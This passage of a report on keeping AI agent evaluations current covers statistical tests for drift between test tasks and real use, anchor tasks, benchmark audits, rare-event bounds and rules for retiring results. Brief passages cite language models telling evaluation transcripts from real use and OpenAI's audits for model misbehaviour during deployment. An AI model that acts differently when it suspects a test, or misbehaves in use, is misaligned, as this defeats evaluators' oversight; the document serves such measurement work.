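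A classifier can also supply the weights for reweighting. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the fact that the classifier's odds match the ratio of the two distributions, up to a known constant. An ideal classifier would give a change across several systems a 71% chance of coming from use, which is odds of 2.5 to 1, the same as the weight in the table.

A classifier's high accuracy doesn't show that the difference it detects matters. It might be right 99% of the time because the evaluator ends every instruction with the same sentence, which may have no effect on the agent. Reading the tasks it classified with the highest confidence will often reveal such a clue.

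Language models can classify transcripts as evaluation or real use without special training. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tests them on 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from real use, and the realism win rate is a paired version of this test. An evaluator who repeats such a test to look for drift should use the same model as the judge each time, because a better one may find more differences even if neither the evaluation nor real use has changed.

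### Measuring similarity

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares tasks in pairs. Gretton and colleagues presented the modern version of the test in 2012. The evaluator chooses a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two tasks, and calculates:

MMD² = average similarity within the test + average similarity within use − 2 × average similarity between them

The simplest kernel equals 1 for two tasks of the same type and 0 otherwise. For the company's two mixes, the result is 0.46 + 0.345 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.065. To judge whether this difference could be due to chance, the evaluator pools the tasks, randomly reassigns the "test" and "use" labels about a thousand times, and recalculates the value each time. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

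*AgentProv* (2026) uses this simple kernel on an agent's choices of tools to check whether a provider is serving the model it claims to. This check can reveal a change in the system behind a test result even if users' requests have stayed the same. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced MMD tests for language models accessed through a provider's service, and *You've Changed* (2025) looks for changes in the features of a model's writing.

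These tests can miss a changed model or flag an unchanged one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an MMD test usually had only about a 5% chance of detecting that a provider had replaced a small model with a compressed copy. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would do as well by chance. Copies of the same model could also look quite different when providers ran them on different software.

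### Testing a model's representations

Tasks written in ordinary language have no ready-made measure of similarity. One solution is to pass each task through a model and compare the numbers it produces. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested this approach on images. They reduced each image to a short list of numbers and compared the two samples, either with MMD or one number at a time. When they made K separate comparisons, they divided the allowed false alarm rate by K (the Bonferroni correction).

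The best method used the output of an image classifier already trained for its ordinary task. It detected 47% of the artificial shifts with 100 images and 70% with 1,000. A classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected 21% and 51%.

Rabanser and colleagues also looked for a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They took the images that most clearly belonged to the new data, found their correct labels, and checked whether the original model failed on them. Agent evaluators could do the same by grading the real jobs that least resemble the test. This needs far fewer grades than a random sample, but it shows how the agent does on unusual jobs rather than on average.

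One of their tests flagged MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images were supposed to have been split at random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly more to the right than those in the test set. The difference was real, but it didn't affect the model's accuracy.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied similar methods to a million WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared samples of 1,000 prompts using MAUVE, which measures how much two collections of text overlap in a model's representation and scores similar collections near 1. Random samples scored 0.96 on average, while samples from different periods scored 0.54, from different groups of users 0.61, and from different places 0.05. Later prompts tended to be longer and have more detailed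 instructions, so requests can change even when the topics stay the same.

Seegmiller and Preum then trained small models on earlier prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts that included the later period. The models with older training data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on one group of users and tested on another lost 88%, although the shift measured by MAUVE was smaller between groups than between periods. This may be partly because the training sets for different periods overlapped. Still, the size of a shift in prompts was a poor guide to how much performance suffered. Seegmiller and Preum summarise their results as a "73% average loss", but this is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in performance. They didn't test whether a large general-purpose model would do worse on the newer prompts.

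### Looking for drift in the results

Evaluators can examine results for signs that a test's answers have leaked or that the system around the model has changed. Comparing requests can't reveal leaked answers.

**Anchor tasks** are a fixed set that an evaluator reruns at intervals on the same version of the same model. If the score changes, the cause must be chance or a change in either the harness or the software that serves the model. Suppose the evaluator reruns 200 anchor tasks and the score falls seven points, because 30 former passes become failures and 16 former failures become passes. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time, so this is only borderline evidence of a change in the harness or serving software.

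Anchor tasks don't require usage data, but for the same reason they can't show that users' requests have changed. The evaluator also needs to keep access to the old model, and to keep the tasks private if newer models will attempt them.

Some benchmarks measure ability too poorly to be useful anchors. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates how the price of AI changes at a given level of quality, checked five benchmarks against a general estimate of models' capability, and two failed. Chess puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with that estimate, and the other benchmark had just 11 usable items.

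**Item response theory** can link an old test to a new one. The earlier capability formula, which separates a task's difficulty b from a model's ability θ, comes from this theory. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends it for comparing models across versions of a benchmark. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so an evaluator who analyses each version separately needs shared tasks to put the results on the same scale.

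Suppose two versions of an evaluation share five tasks, and four of these have difficulties 0.6 lower in the new analysis. The evaluator adds 0.6 to all the new difficulties and abilities to compare models across versions. If the fifth task's difficulty is 2 lower, it has become unusually easy, perhaps because its answer leaked, and the evaluator should leave it out of the correction. But if all five had leaked, none would stand out, and the correction would be too large and overstate the newer models' ability.

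Linking requires each model's result on each task and assumes that results on different tasks are independent once ability is taken into account, which is doubtful when many tasks come from the same software project. *Position* adds that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates because they failed different tasks, so a linked ability is not equivalent to a pass rate. Fithian describes a related trade-off. METR's time horizon expresses ability in human working time, which is easy to interpret, while Epoch AI's Capabilities Index lacks such a unit because it combines many benchmarks. Neither kind of link connects test results to actual use.

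**Forecast errors** can show when evaluations have drifted from real conditions. Suppose a company forecasts a success rate of 54.5% and has people grade 200 real jobs each month. Control limits set three standard errors from the forecast would be 44% and 65%, and an accurate forecast would produce a false alarm about once in 370 months. If the real rate is 47%, each month has about a 19% chance of an alarm. Over three months, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 47% if each month were checked separately, and about 75% if the 600 jobs were pooled.

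These limits account only for chance in choosing the jobs. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI had adjusted the models' instructions in those periods. A company would therefore need to base its limits on several months of past variation. A forecast error can come from any source of drift, so finding the cause takes a further comparison, such as OpenAI's replay of new conversations.

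**Scheduled audits** look for faulty or leaked tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish results for each task, because outsiders can't find suspicious tasks from an overall score. For example, if strong models fail a task more often than weak models do, its official answer may be wrong.

Auditors should sample some tasks at random, including those that models pass. If they find no faults in 59 randomly chosen tasks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all the tasks are faulty. But faults can cluster in particular subjects. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found errors in 6.49% of all MMLU questions but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, so an audit of the whole benchmark wouldn't justify relying on its virology score. Tasks without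 faults can still be out of date, so audits also need to compare them with recent use.

### False alarms and sample size

A company that checks 20 independent measures monthly, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each month. The Bonferroni correction reduces the allowed rate for each measure to 0.25% but makes real changes harder to detect. It is often better to choose a few measures in advance and treat the rest as clues for further investigation.

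Very large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. With a million tasks from each source, an evaluator could detect a fall in the share of bug fixes from 60% to 59.7%. Even if the hardest type of task took up the whole 0.3 points, the agent's success rate would fall by less than 0.2 points. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) tests whether a difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance, rather than whether it is exactly zero. For the company, a useful tolerance would be the smallest change in the success rate that would affect its decision.

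An event that never appears in a sample can still have a rate above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 300,000 trials produce no events, the upper limit is about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a system that handles ten million requests a week would produce about 100 events a week.

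The bound also holds only if the evaluator notices every event. If an automatic grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 2 in 100,000. If the trials come in groups of ten, and all the trials in a group always have the same outcome, only 30,000 are independent and the bound rises to 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI used a stricter calculation for new kinds of misbehaviour. Its audit covered about 700,000 replies, and Williams and colleagues assumed that it would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which gave a threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 replies. This is nearly seven times the limit that the 3/n rule gives for the same sample, mostly because the calculation required ten occurrences rather than one.

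### Events too rare or harmful to wait for

Evaluators can learn more about a rare failure by testing only the situations in which it could happen. Suppose the company's agent can send money to the wrong account only in the 1% of jobs that give it access to payments. If it makes no such mistake in 3,000 simulated payment jobs, the failure rate in payment jobs is probably below 1 in 1,000. The rate across all jobs is then probably below 1 in 100,000, which is the same bound as before with a hundredth of the trials.

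This approach also lets the company count the jobs with access to payments every day, without waiting for a mistake. If their share rises from 1% to 5%, the bound across all jobs rises to 1 in 20,000, even though the agent hasn't changed. But the method only works if the company knows where the failure can occur. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but acknowledge that this won't help if a new model has abilities that weren't needed in old conversations.

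When a catastrophe has never happened, evaluators have no examples of real use to compare with the test. They can still track the test's assumptions, such as the defences on a typical network, and have security experts review them regularly. Evaluators can then learn that a result is out of date, but not what the correct result would be.

### When outsiders have no usage data

Outside evaluators can rerun anchor tasks and audit public benchmarks, but usually can't see what people ask an AI system to do. Public conversations are a partial substitute, as OpenAI's test with WildChat showed. Companies that use AI can sample their own requests, which are more relevant to their decisions than the developer's overall traffic.

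Developers could help without releasing any conversations. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing deployment-weighted scores for a few standard settings, which requires only a score for each type of task and that type's share of use. An outsider who had the shares of use in the example could calculate the 54.5% without reading any requests.

Suppose a developer disclosed only that bug fixes make up at most half of use and that changes across several systems make up at least a fifth. If the success rates from the test still apply, an outsider could work out that the overall success rate in use is at most 59%. The developer has an interest in defining the task types favourably, so an independent auditor should check how tasks were sorted in a sample of the private data.

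### When to rerun, qualify or retire a result

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, leaked answers, obsolete tasks and assumptions that no longer hold. They distinguish full from partial retirement, in which the evaluator repairs the benchmark or removes part of it. They also want a public report that explains how to interpret past results, and a retirement plan from the day the benchmark is created. Governments or independent panels could also retire a test, since its designers may have moved on to other work and developers may want to keep a test they score well on. San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately don't set numerical thresholds for retirement.

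In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure how saturated a benchmark is. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, then calculate exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the benchmark can't separate the leading models. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation.

The saturation index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of n tasks as if it had only √n. For a 400-task test on which the top scores run from 92% to 88%, the index is 0.84, which counts as high saturation. Using all 400 tasks would make it 0.03, which counts as low. Changing the method this way hardly affected the ranking of the 60 benchmarks, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category.

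Age isn't a reliable reason to retire a benchmark either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that in the same study, 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) counts wide use in a benchmark's favour, although wide use also gives developers more reason to tailor their models to it.

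A practical rule has to start from the decision that depends on the result. Suppose the company will rely on its agent only if it succeeds at 60% or more of its work, and wants the estimate to be within five points. It could fix the following rule in advance:

1. **Rerun** the test if the model, harness or serving software has changed, or if anchor results have moved by more than chance would explain.
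2. **Retire** the result if faulty or leaked tasks could change the score by more than five points and the evaluator can't repair or replace them.
3. **Retire** it for this decision if more than 10% of current work belongs to types the test lacks, until the evaluator adds such tasks. The success rate on that work could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall estimate couldn't reliably stay within five points.
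4. **Qualify** the result if reweighting moves it by more than five points. The evaluator should publish both scores, the date of the usage sample, and the assumption that success within each type is unchanged.
5. **Rerun** the test with fresh tasks from use if graded jobs differ from the reweighted score by more than five points. If the difference is within the margin of error, the new run should also have more tasks.

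In the example, the software and anchor results are unchanged, an audit finds no serious faults, and the test covers every type of work. Reweighting lowers the score by 10.5 points to 54.5%, so the company qualifies the result. It then grades 200 recent jobs and finds that the agent succeeded at 94 (47%). This is 7.5 points below the reweighted score, but the combined margin of error is about 12 points, mostly because the test has only 100 tasks. The company can't yet tell whether the work has become harder or the test result was lucky, so it reruns the test with more tasks, especially of the two harder types.

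The company can decide without waiting for the new run, because the graded jobs indicate a success rate between about 40% and 54%, below the 60% it requires. If it later used the same test to choose between two leading agents, it might have to retire the test for that purpose too, since two agents that differ by five percentage points could easily rank in the wrong order on 100 tasks.
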